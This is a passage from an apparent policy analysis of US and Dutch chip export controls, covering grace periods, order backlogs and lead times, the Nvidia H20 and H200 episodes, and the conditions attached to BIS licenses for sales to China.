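BIS later used the same power to shorten a grace period it had already announced. It released revised chip controls on October 17, 2023, to take effect on November 17. On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement for its most powerful data center chips applied immediately. Nvidia, which had the most to ship, lost 25 days of sales, while other sellers kept the published date. WilmerHale notes that the November 2026 rule adds an "is informed" provision, so BIS can also impose the remote access controls on named companies this way.

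### High-bandwidth memory in December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its first controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024. The rule took effect that day, but its parts had different compliance dates. New red flags applied immediately. The HBM controls and several foreign direct product rules applied from December 31, so for 29 days suppliers could still sell HBM to Chinese customers as before.

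Reuters reported in early August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected export controls, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The official notice period therefore covered only the last month of a rush that had begun at least four months earlier.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in September 2025 that China had accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM before the control, mostly from Samsung. Huawei's main AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025. If that estimate is right, the stockpile delayed much of the control's effect by about a year.

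The 29-day grace period accounts for only part of the total, which includes purchases Chinese companies made in the summer, well before December. HBM takes months to make, so during the grace period suppliers could mostly ship only memory they had already made, but some of that memory might otherwise have gone to other customers. Immediate compliance would have kept December's shipments out of China, though it would not have prevented the earlier purchases.

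### ASML's shipments to China in 2023

ASML, a Dutch company, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. The Netherlands controls their export under its own law. In January 2023 the press reported that the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed with the United States to restrict sales to China, and in March the Dutch trade minister told parliament that controls were coming. The Dutch government published the controls on June 30, and they took effect on September 1. They covered the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and newer models of ASML's immersion machines, which print finer patterns by shining light through a thin layer of water.

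Shipments continued after September 1 because the Dutch government gave ASML licenses to ship until the end of 2023. ASML said it was unlikely to get licenses to deliver to Chinese customers from January 2024. Chinese chipmakers thus had almost a year between the first reports and the end of shipments.

ASML's quarterly sales to China rose sharply in that time, from about €0.4 billion at the start of 2023 to about €2.4 billion in the third quarter. China accounted for 14% of ASML's revenue from machines in 2022. In 2023 the share was 8% in the first quarter, 24% in the second, 46% in the third and 39% in the fourth.

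Part of the increase was probably a rush to beat the deadline, but ASML said it was catching up on unfilled orders. For years it had been unable to meet demand, and Chinese customers had received fewer than half of the machines they wanted. When customers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML used the free capacity for Chinese orders, many of them from 2022 or earlier. Most were for older machines that the Dutch rule didn't restrict.

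The 2024 figures support this explanation. China's share was 49% in each of the first two quarters, after the licenses had ended. ASML also estimated that the Dutch and American restrictions together would affect only 10% to 15% of its 2023 sales to China. So although the window let Chinese companies buy some of the best machines still available to them, it accounts for a minority of the surge.

ASML announced on January 1, 2024 that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a license for shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked ASML to cancel some of these deliveries. The customers had relied on a license with an end date, but the government could withdraw it earlier. A savings clause in a regulation is somewhat safer, because a government would normally have to amend the regulation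 to remove it.

The Netherlands gave far less notice the next time. On September 6, 2024, it extended its licensing requirement to two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, effective the next day.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule had the longest notice period, which ended with BIS abandoning the rule. BIS had released it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licensing system that would give companies in the United States and 18 partner countries broad access, while most other countries would face national caps. Under an exception, a small buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s.

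Exporters didn't have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, and other parts would apply only from January 15, 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The comment period also closed on May 15, so companies had four months both to prepare for the rule and to argue against it.

Nvidia criticized the AI Diffusion Rule on the day of its release. Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the caps on friendly countries, and the European Commission objected that some EU members would get less access to chips than others. On May 13, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it.

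It is hard to say how much the notice period mattered. A new president with different views took office a week after the rule's release, and he could have rescinded it even if companies had been obeying it since January. But the delay made rescission easier, because no government had negotiated a cap under the rule, no exporter had reorganized its business around one, and BIS had nothing to undo.

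BIS then left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. An exporter that sent H200s to Malaysia without a license in early 2026 was relying on an announcement, because the regulations still required a license worldwide.

The AI Diffusion Rule had also moved older requirements to new places in the EAR, which caused a more serious problem. One was the license requirement for companies with Chinese parents, in force since November 2023. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether this requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, more than a year after announcing the pause, BIS said that it did, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Until then, a company could have broken the law while believing that BIS had suspended the requirement.

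According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the formal rescission in November 2026 removed the country tiers, a control on the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) and the exception for small buyers. BIS kept two parts of the rule, a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

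### How much notice to give

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has publicly defended giving short notice. After the October 2022 controls, commenters asked for delays before future rules took effect so that companies could study them, and one said BIS hadn't seemed ready to explain the rule. In 2023, BIS agreed that longer delays reduce confusion, but argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese companies buy key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It gave 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 provisions.

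Another commenter wanted BIS to publish drafts before final rules, as it had during an earlier reform of export controls. BIS replied that the goods in that reform were already under control, so there was less urgency. Advance notice does little harm when buyers already need a license, but when goods can ship freely until the rule takes effect, buyers can use the extra time to stockpile.

BIS also treats companies on the Entity List differently from whole industries. On October 17, 2023, it released chip and equipment controls with a month's notice, but the same day it added 13 Chinese entities that develop AI chips to the list with immediate effect. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* lists both dates. A listed company knows that the control is aimed at it, so it would have a strong reason to buy during a grace period.

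Short notice harms some people the controls aren't meant to hurt. Under the November 2026 rule, designers of advanced chips based in Israel can't qualify for the temporary "authorized" status available to designers in Taiwan and many partner countries. Holland & Knight expected them to face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them. A month's warning would have let such a company apply for approval, finish its current wafers or tell its customers to expect a delay. Without that warning, the foundry is left with chips it can't release and may not be able to sell to anyone else, because it made them to one customer's design.

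The objection that notice gives companies time to lobby seems weaker than the one about stockpiling, because they can lobby just as well after a rule takes effect. Giving no notice didn't protect one 2025 rule from political pressure. On September 30, 2025, BIS published a rule, effective immediately, that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones (Mondaq, *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through A New "50 Percent" Rule*, 2025). China responded with broad new controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Six weeks after publishing the rule, BIS (2025) suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce.

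Leaks also weaken the case for keeping the official grace period very short. Chinese buyers of HBM and lithography machines knew from the press that controls were likely, months before any government published them. BIS has to consult other agencies, and often allied governments, so it can rarely keep a large rule secret. A shorter official period would still have stopped the final shipments, which matters when a supplier has finished stock ready to ship.

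An ordinary savings clause raises few of these problems. It covers only a few days of air freight, and a buyer can add shipments only if it learns of the rule before the cut-off date. Even so, the three days between the release and publication of the November 2026 rule gave sellers with finished servers a chance to get them onto trucks. A delayed compliance date is riskier because a buyer can obtain as much as the supplier has in stock and is willing to divert from other customers.

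BIS doesn't have to give everyone the same grace period. It could stop sales to Chinese companies immediately and give suppliers several months to finish orders for customers elsewhere, with limits on quantity to catch anyone who suddenly orders far more than usual. The exemptions Nvidia received in 2022 were a small version of this. They kept its development work and its American customers' systems running while its sales to China waited for licenses.

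## Long lead times and orders placed before a rule

The number of ordered chips a new control stops depends mainly on the lead time between order and delivery and on how much notice BIS gives before it requires licenses. When the lead time is long and the notice is short, the control applies to most of the backlog of accepted but undelivered orders.

### A simple model of the backlog

The numbers in this model are hypothetical. Suppose Chinese companies order chips at a steady rate of q a month, and each order takes L months to arrive. At any moment, everything they ordered in the last L months is still undelivered, so the backlog is qL. BIS then announces a control that takes effect after N months. Suppliers go on delivering at the usual rate until that date, so qN chips get through and the control stops the rest:

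Share of the backlog stopped = 1 − N/L

If buyers order 50,000 chips a month (q), the lead time is nine months (L) and the notice period is one month (N), the backlog is 450,000 chips. Of these, 50,000 arrive during the notice period, and the control stops the other 400,000, or 89%. Placing new orders during that month doesn't help the buyers, because even a chip ordered on the day of the announcement would arrive eight months after the control takes effect.

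Sellers may also hold finished chips that they can ship early. If they rush out 100,000 on top of normal deliveries, the control stops only 300,000 of the 450,000 chips, or 67%. The rushed chips equal two months of normal deliveries, so they have the same effect as two more months of notice. If the control covered only new contracts, as section 6(m) required for some controls after 1985, it would stop none of the 450,000, and buyers would keep receiving chips at the full rate for nine months.

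This table gives the share of the backlog stopped for different lead times, assuming nobody rushes out finished stock. Five days is roughly what a savings clause gives air freight, and four months is the notice BIS gave for the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Lead time | 5 days' notice | 1 month's notice | 4 months' notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 94% | 67% | 0% |
| 6 months | 97% | 83% | 33% |
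| 9 months | 98% | 89% | 56% |
| 12 months | 99% | 92% | 67% |

A high percentage of chips stopped can make the control look more effective than it is. Suppose buyers expect a rule and double their orders for the last three months before the announcement. The backlog grows to 600,000 chips, but the extra orders are at the back of the queue, so the same 50,000 chips arrive during the notice period. The share stopped rises from 89% to 92%, although buyers end up with as many chips as before. The model also leaves out the time BIS spends writing the rule, when 50,000 chips a month ship regardless of the lead time. And it counts chips as stopped on the day the control takes effect, even if the government later allows their export.

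### How long buyers wait now

Nine months is a realistic lead time for an AI chip in short supply. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that buyers of Nvidia's AI chips waited eight to eleven months in late 2023, but only three to four months by February 2024, after supply had grown. In the model, a month's notice would let about a tenth of the backlog through at the longer lead times and about a third at the shorter ones.

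Memory accounts for much of the wait. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, said in 2024 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes more than two quarters from the start of wafer production to final packaging. Building the finished chips into servers takes less time. Nvidia has warned in its annual reports that lead times on its orders to suppliers have sometimes exceeded 12 months.

Nvidia doesn't publish a current lead time for each product, but its latest results suggest that buyers are still ordering well ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), which covers the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, reports that chief financial officer Colette Kress said demand still exceeded supply. She also said Nvidia was absorbing higher costs to honor the prices in purchase orders it had already accepted, which would lower its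 gross margin to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January. Orders at old prices must therefore make up a sizable part of this winter's deliveries.

### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia commits to its own purchases even earlier. At the end of October 2026, it had promised to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months before and $119 billion three months before that. A year earlier, the comparable figure was $50.3 billion, according to the financial commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, and Nvidia said then that it was ordering to secure parts with long lead times.

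Of the $390 billion, $69 billion is due by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion the year after, and $26 billion later than that. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear agreements to buy memory. Based on its revenue and margin, the goods it sold last quarter cost about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than 13 quarters of costs at that rate. Nvidia expects to grow quickly, so it should work through them sooner.

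When an export control blocks Nvidia from filling a customer's order, Nvidia still owes its suppliers for what it committed to buy. The size of its loss depends on whether it can use those purchases elsewhere. Nvidia can often put memory bought for one data center chip into another, and it can use a wafer slot at TSMC to make a different design. But a finished chip designed for Chinese customers has few other buyers.

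### How the wait helps BIS and works against it

When lead times are long, the rule takes effect while most of the ordered goods are still with suppliers who obey US law. BIS can stop an undelivered chip by refusing a license. Once the chip is in a data center in Johor, BIS has to find out who is using it and may have no way to get it back.

The same wait means that many chips are already in production when a control is announced. Suppose each chip in the model spends the last six months before delivery in production. On the day of the announcement, suppliers are working on 300,000 of the 450,000 chips. They ship 50,000 of these during the month's notice, which leaves 250,000 finished or half-finished chips that they can't sell if the design suits only one market. If a chip sells for $25,000 and buyers pay a fifth in advance, the buyers have $2 billion in deposits tied up in the 400,000 chips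 that the control stopped.

These losses give the designer, its suppliers and its customers reason to ask the government to relent. The stranded stock also makes the control easier to undo quickly. If the government relents after three months, chips already in a warehouse can ship that week, whereas a new order would take nine months to arrive. The control would then have only delayed the stranded chips.

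Three episodes since 2023 test these ideas, though companies rarely disclose individual orders, and some of the figures are press reports.

### The A800 and H800 orders

To stay within the October 2022 controls, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. On October 31, after BIS had announced controls on the A800 and H800, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders due in 2024.

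Both reports are often summarized as "$5 billion", but only the first total includes chips due in 2023. Nvidia confirmed neither total. The second fits the timing of the rule better.

The rule gave a month's notice from October 17. According to the Journal, Nvidia had already delivered the 2023 orders and was trying to send some of the 2024 chips early, so almost none of the $5 billion was originally scheduled for delivery during the notice period. Nvidia could ship more before the rule took effect only by rushing deliveries, until the government cut the company's notice short on October 23.

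Nvidia's data center business sold $14.5 billion that quarter, and China usually accounted for 20–25% of data center sales. At that pace, Nvidia would have sold roughly $0.8 billion to $1 billion to China in the 25 days lost to the earlier date, or about a sixth to a fifth of the reported orders. It could have sent more by diverting chips meant for other customers. With the original notice, the rule might have stopped only about 80% of the orders, and the earlier date brought that close to 100%.

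The sales stopped, and Nvidia said that China's share of its data center revenue fell to a mid-single-digit percentage in the following quarter. Yet Nvidia lost little. It told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect because demand was so strong elsewhere. The A800 and H800 also used the same processors as the A100 and H100, which customers around the world were waiting for.

The Chinese companies didn't get the chips they had ordered, but Nvidia soon designed the H20 for them. It was just under the new limits, with a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H200's. Its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it useful for running large models. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024. The 2023 control had therefore changed what the buyers could order, and a large new backlog built up for a chip with little demand outside China.

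### The H20 in 2025

Chinese companies hurried to buy Nvidia's H20 chip in early 2025, partly because they expected the U.S. government to restrict it. The Information, a technology news site, reported that they ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. On April 9 the U.S. government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, effective immediately. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

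Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between January 27, when its quarter began, and April 9. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that it had expected to deliver by the end of April, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Over the two quarters, the control blocked about $10.5 billion of the $15.1 billion that Nvidia had expected to sell, or 70%. If The Information's figure is right, Chinese buyers had received less than a third of their recent orders when the letter arrived. The rest were too far back in the queue to ship in time, like the late orders in the model.

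This time the stopped orders were expensive for the seller. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, less than the $5.5 billion maximum it had warned of, because it could reuse some materials. The charge covered excess stock and purchase obligations to suppliers, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing. The same requirement applied to AMD's MI308, which AMD had also built to satisfy the earlier limits. Quartz's *The new bottleneck in the AI race* (2025) describes an $800 million charge that cut AMD's gross margin for the quarter from about 54% to 43%. AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion of revenue that year.

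On July 14, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses for the H20, and AMD received a similar assurance for the MI308. Reuters reported later that month that Nvidia held 600,000 to 700,000 H20s and had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC.

It's hard to tell how much the stranded stock contributed to the reversal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued publicly that the control only helped Chinese rivals, and the company had billions of dollars at stake. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the change to a trade deal over rare earth magnets and also defended it as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. The government might have made the same deal even if Nvidia had held no stock. The stock did allow the government to offer China chips that could ship immediately.

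When the licenses came in August, officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, an unusual condition. Nvidia told investors that no regulation had put this into law. Lawyers pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Few of the old orders came back. In late July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials then reportedly urged companies not to buy it. In August Nvidia told investors that it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the political problems eased. It sold about $50 million. According to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia said large orders never materialized because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. Outside China, Nvidia had found one customer for about $650 million of H20s.

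The simple model describes April well, because a control with no notice caught everything still undelivered, but it leaves out that buyers can change their minds. A Chinese company that wanted H20s in March had four months to consider other chips before the first licenses arrived, and by then its own government was discouraging the purchase. Even a temporary BIS control could therefore have effects that outlast it. The reversal also didn't let Nvidia recover most of what it had written off.

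### The November 2026 halt

The rule of November 19, 2026 applied to buyers outside China, so it put a different set of orders at risk. A week later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reprints the story, which cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Dell and Super Micro had told customers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Nvidia declined to comment, and the sources did not know whether the halt was temporary.

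Four of the five countries that the rule added are on this list, and the reports don't mention the fifth, Brazil. If the halt also applies to American-owned companies, which can still receive chips without a license, it goes further than BIS required. Nvidia had reasons to be cautious. The Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* says the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List the day before the story appeared. Huang had resigned on November 12 after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

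In the model's terms, notice was close to zero and the halt stopped almost the whole backlog for these countries. The formula counts every stopped chip as a success, including those in orders that BIS might have licensed, such as servers for a Malaysian bank.

The size of that backlog is unknown. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but that includes some sales to Taiwan and China, and chips sold through Singapore may ship to another country. Nvidia's forecast doesn't help estimate the backlog either. On November 17 it predicted revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter and assumed no data center chip sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to a Malaysian cloud company probably don't count as Chinese in that forecast, even if the company rents the chips to ByteDance.

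#### Loans that depended on the chips

Lenders reacted almost as quickly as the server makers. Aolani, a Singapore-based cloud company, planned to buy Nvidia chips and lease their computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some of its bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit they had agreed to provide, and CNA reports that ByteDance may drop the deal. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026) puts the loan at $480 million and lists several other financings in trouble, citing Bloomberg for some.

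In September, lenders had signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion for Zankore, which is building an AI cloud business in Indonesia. After the rule took effect, banks including Citigroup, ING, Natixis and United Overseas Bank asked Zankore to confirm that its chips could legally be sent to Indonesia and operate there, even for remote customers. Báo Mới's *Dự án trung tâm dữ liệu AI Đông Nam Á* adds that the banks were also weighing the chance that the United States would delay, refuse or revoke a license.

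| Borrower | Size of loan | Location of the project | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aolani | About $500 million | Company based in Singapore | Some lenders stopped issuing credit |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia | One bank declined to take part |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Thailand | At least one fund declined to take part |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Indonesia | Banks asked for proof that the chips can legally ship |
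| Bridge Data Centers | $6.6 billion | Malaysia | Under review |

These loans total almost $11 billion, but the reports describe credit stopping only for Aolani's, about 5% of the total. Bankers told Báo Mới's sources that closer checks didn't mean they were leaving the market. Natixis counts $48 billion of syndicated data center loans in Southeast Asia since 2023, so the table covers less than a quarter of that lending.

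The checks could continue after the halt ends. A lawyer at Reed Smith said that lenders may require borrowers to show a US license before drawing money to buy chips. A cloud company would then need a license before it could pay for its order, and a supplier has little reason to hold a place in the queue for a customer that can't pay. If BIS approved the export months later, the order might no longer exist.

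#### Cancelled business and unsold chips

The largest estimate of the damage comes from SemiAnalysis, which is tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary of the firm's December 4 post (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). The post, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that servers already on order can't ship, banks have put loans on hold, and data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

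The $12.58 billion figure combines cancelled contracts with delayed ones, which may still go ahead if the operator gets a license or finds another tenant. It is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the firm had seen cancelled in the first two weeks. It also measures cloud business, which can include years of rent, so it can't be compared directly with the $10.5 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia lost in 2025.

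The timetable makes some delay likely. Operators that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. An executive at one cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply. Until operators learn who qualifies, suppliers risk shipping chips to a data center that may soon have to turn away its main customer.

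Sellers of Nvidia's chips have responded by refusing to supply neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that before the rule, Nvidia refused only customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

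Leon also describes thousands of Nvidia B300s, one of the company's most powerful chips, that sellers had intended for data centers serving Chinese firms and now have to place elsewhere. The rent for a B300 had fallen about 7% over the past month, but part of that month came before the rule, so the halt may not explain the whole decline. The loss per chip still looks small compared with the H20, most of which Nvidia had to write off, since an American cloud company can use a B300 as easily as a Malaysian one can.

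The hardware is therefore likely to sell, as the A800 and H800 processors did in 2023. The Southeast Asian operators are more exposed, because a data center in Johor is much harder to move than a server.

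## License conditions and the H200 sales to China

BIS can grant a license, refuse it, or grant it with conditions. The seller can meet some conditions, such as a laboratory test, before the goods leave. Others, called safeguard conditions, bind the buyer after delivery, such as a requirement to screen the customers who rent its chips. The rule of January 15, 2026 on H200 sales to China contains both kinds. BIS normally keeps the terms of individual licenses confidential, so this published list of conditions is unusually informative.

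According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 and similar chips. The rule followed five weeks later and lists nine certifications an applicant must make to get case-by-case review.

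### Who vouches for what

Nvidia or AMD, as the applicant, signs every certification, including the ones about what the buyer will do. This table groups them by subject.

| Condition | Who supplies the facts | What BIS can check | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s | The seller | Published specifications and test results | Before export |
| No delay to US orders | The seller | Order books and delivery dates | Before approval and while shipments continue |
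| No diversion of foundry capacity | The seller | Wafer orders | Before approval and while shipments continue |
| China and Macau receive at most 50% of US shipments | The seller | Sales records and export filings | Mainly at application |
| No military or blacklisted users | The seller, relying partly on the buyer | Corporate records, US lists and intelligence | Mainly before approval |
| Customer screening and physical security | The buyer, through the seller | Written procedures, plus site visits if China's government cooperates | Mainly at application |
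| List of remote users | The buyer, through the seller | The names on the list, but not who logs in | At application |
| Sample testing | A US laboratory | The laboratory's certificate and independence | Before every export |

The Bureau of Industry and Security promises in the rule to confirm the certifications "routinely", by any method it considers appropriate. The rule sets no schedule for inspections or reports after delivery, though individual licenses may add one.

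The rule also has no penalty of its own, so the general provisions of the EAR apply. Making a false statement to BIS or breaking a license condition is a violation. BIS can revoke the license, issue a denial order or impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. It can fine a company even if the company didn't know it was breaking the rules. ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 for an H200. At that price, the maximum fine on an order of 75,000 chips would be about $4 billion.

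These penalties work best against Nvidia and AMD, which have assets in the United States and need BIS's approval for future sales. Under the EAR, a license holder is responsible for meeting the license's conditions, except those directed at another party. If a Chinese buyer lies about its customers and Nvidia had no reason to suspect it, BIS can add the buyer to the Entity List, which blocks later shipments but doesn't recover chips already delivered.

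### Performance limits and the laboratory test

BIS's summary of the rule limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026. The binding text doesn't include this limit, but applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch. The 50% cap has a similar effect. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have almost no US shipments, so its cap would be close to zero.

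The laboratory that tests each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It picks the sample itself, and it may not have a financial stake in any party to the deal. It confirms that the chips' total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity don't exceed the figures in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. The laboratory's clients then lose case-by-case review until they name another laboratory.

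BIS said in a press release, quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), that the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security", but the binding text requires them to verify only performance. Testing is still the easiest condition to enforce, because an independent party does it in the United States before the chips leave. The H200's speed was never seriously in doubt, though, and the tests don't address the open questions about who will use the chips.

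### US orders and foundry capacity

Under the supply condition, exports to China must not delay a US customer's order for any of the seller's advanced chips. An H200 shipment that held up an order for Blackwell, Nvidia's next chip generation after the H200, would therefore violate the condition.

The text takes "normal lead times" into account but does not define them. Suppose US buyers of a chip usually wait nine months. A buyer that waits nine months does not count as delayed, even if it would have waited only eight without the Chinese orders. The normal wait grows in a shortage, so the certification becomes easier to give when Chinese orders are most likely to hurt US buyers.

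Checking the foundry condition is harder. The applicant certifies that exports to China won't use capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. BIS can ask how many H200 wafers Nvidia ordered, but not even TSMC knows for certain what it would have made instead. Nvidia told Reuters that licensed sales wouldn't affect its US customers. ServerNews says Nvidia had asked TSMC to increase H200 production. Both can be true if TSMC had spare capacity.

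### The 50% cap

If C is the number of chips of one product exported to China and Macau, and U is the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States, the cap is:

C ≤ 0.5 × U

Exporting 900,000 H200s would therefore require shipping 1.8 million in the United States. The binding text uses total TPP instead of the number of chips, but the result is the same for a single product because all its chips have the same TPP.

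U covers the period from the product's launch to the date of the application, so Nvidia can count H200s that American companies bought in 2024, even if those companies now buy newer chips. Nvidia also has to know where its customers use the chips, and a US cloud company can install a server in Ohio or in Ireland.

It is unclear how the rule applies to several applications filed at once. Suppose AMD has shipped 200,000 units of a chip in the United States, which gives a limit of 100,000, and it files four applications for 75,000 each. Each application is under the limit, but together they total 300,000. The word "aggregate" in the rule suggests that BIS should add them up. The rule doesn't specify whether chips approved but not yet shipped count toward the total.

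### What the buyer promises

Several certifications depend on the ultimate consignee, the company that will finally receive the chips. The applicant must describe that company's physical security and customer screening, and confirm that no military or blacklisted organization will use the chips, directly or by remote access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also list the intended remote users who are in China or seven other countries, or have parent companies there.

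A Chinese bank that wants H200s for its own use can easily meet the last requirement. But a cloud company such as Alibaba has most of its customers in China, so a complete list would name nearly everyone likely to rent the chips. The list also goes out of date as new customers sign up. The seller has to tell BIS about important changes but usually learns of them only if the buyer mentions them.

Another condition bars cloud buyers and their customers from transferring the weights of models trained on the chips to users not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Several companies that BIS approved, including Alibaba and Tencent, publish the weights of some of their models for anyone to download. On a literal reading, they couldn't do this with a model trained on licensed H200s. The rule doesn't mention published models, and BIS would struggle to prove which chips a company had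 used to train one.

### The 25% tariff

When Trump announced the sales, he said 25% would go to the United States. US customs collects this as an import duty of 25% of the chips' value when they enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Charging a duty avoids the constitutional objection that lawyers had raised to the government's 15% share of H20 revenue. The duty is $6,750 on a $27,000 chip, or about $506 million on 75,000 chips.

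The same detour allows the laboratory test and makes the final leg an export from the United States, as the January policy requires.

Under US customs law, importers can usually get back most of the duty on goods they re-export. Trump's proclamation imposing the tariff rules out that refund, which would have left the government with very little of the money. It also exempts chips for data centers in the United States, so the duty falls mainly on chips bound for China. The tariff isn't a license condition, so BIS doesn't handle cases of underpayment, which violate customs law.

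### Orders, prepayment and Beijing's limits

By the end of 2025, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to Reuters reporting relayed by ServerNews. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, including 100,000 in modules that combine the chip with an Nvidia processor, so it could fill only about a third of the orders without new production. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes Nvidia's plan to send 40,000 to 80,000 chips first and take orders for new capacity from the second quarter of 2026.

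Reuters reported in January 2026 that Nvidia wanted full payment in advance, with no cancellations, changes or refunds, though some buyers could offer insurance or collateral instead. Nvidia responded that it would never make customers pay for products they didn't receive, which is hard to reconcile with a no-refund term. After the H20 write-off, Nvidia had good reason to make buyers bear the risk of another policy change.

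The buyers also needed permission from their own government. Chinese officials held emergency meetings in December and considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200 purchase. They asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many chips they needed and for what, according to a report by The Information cited in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Early in 2026, Reuters reported that the same three companies had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. The approval was probably from China, because the US licenses published later allowed the three companies only about 225,000 Nvidia chips.

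Beijing then became stricter, or at least slower to approve imports. In July The Information reported that officials would allow limited purchases for training AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total, but wanted companies to run the models on Chinese processors. By November the government still hadn't approved large imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

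### What BIS approved

On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data for these chips. The Export Control Reform Act lets the committee release such records when keeping them secret would be against the national interest. Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. According to the summary of the records in Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications by May 11.

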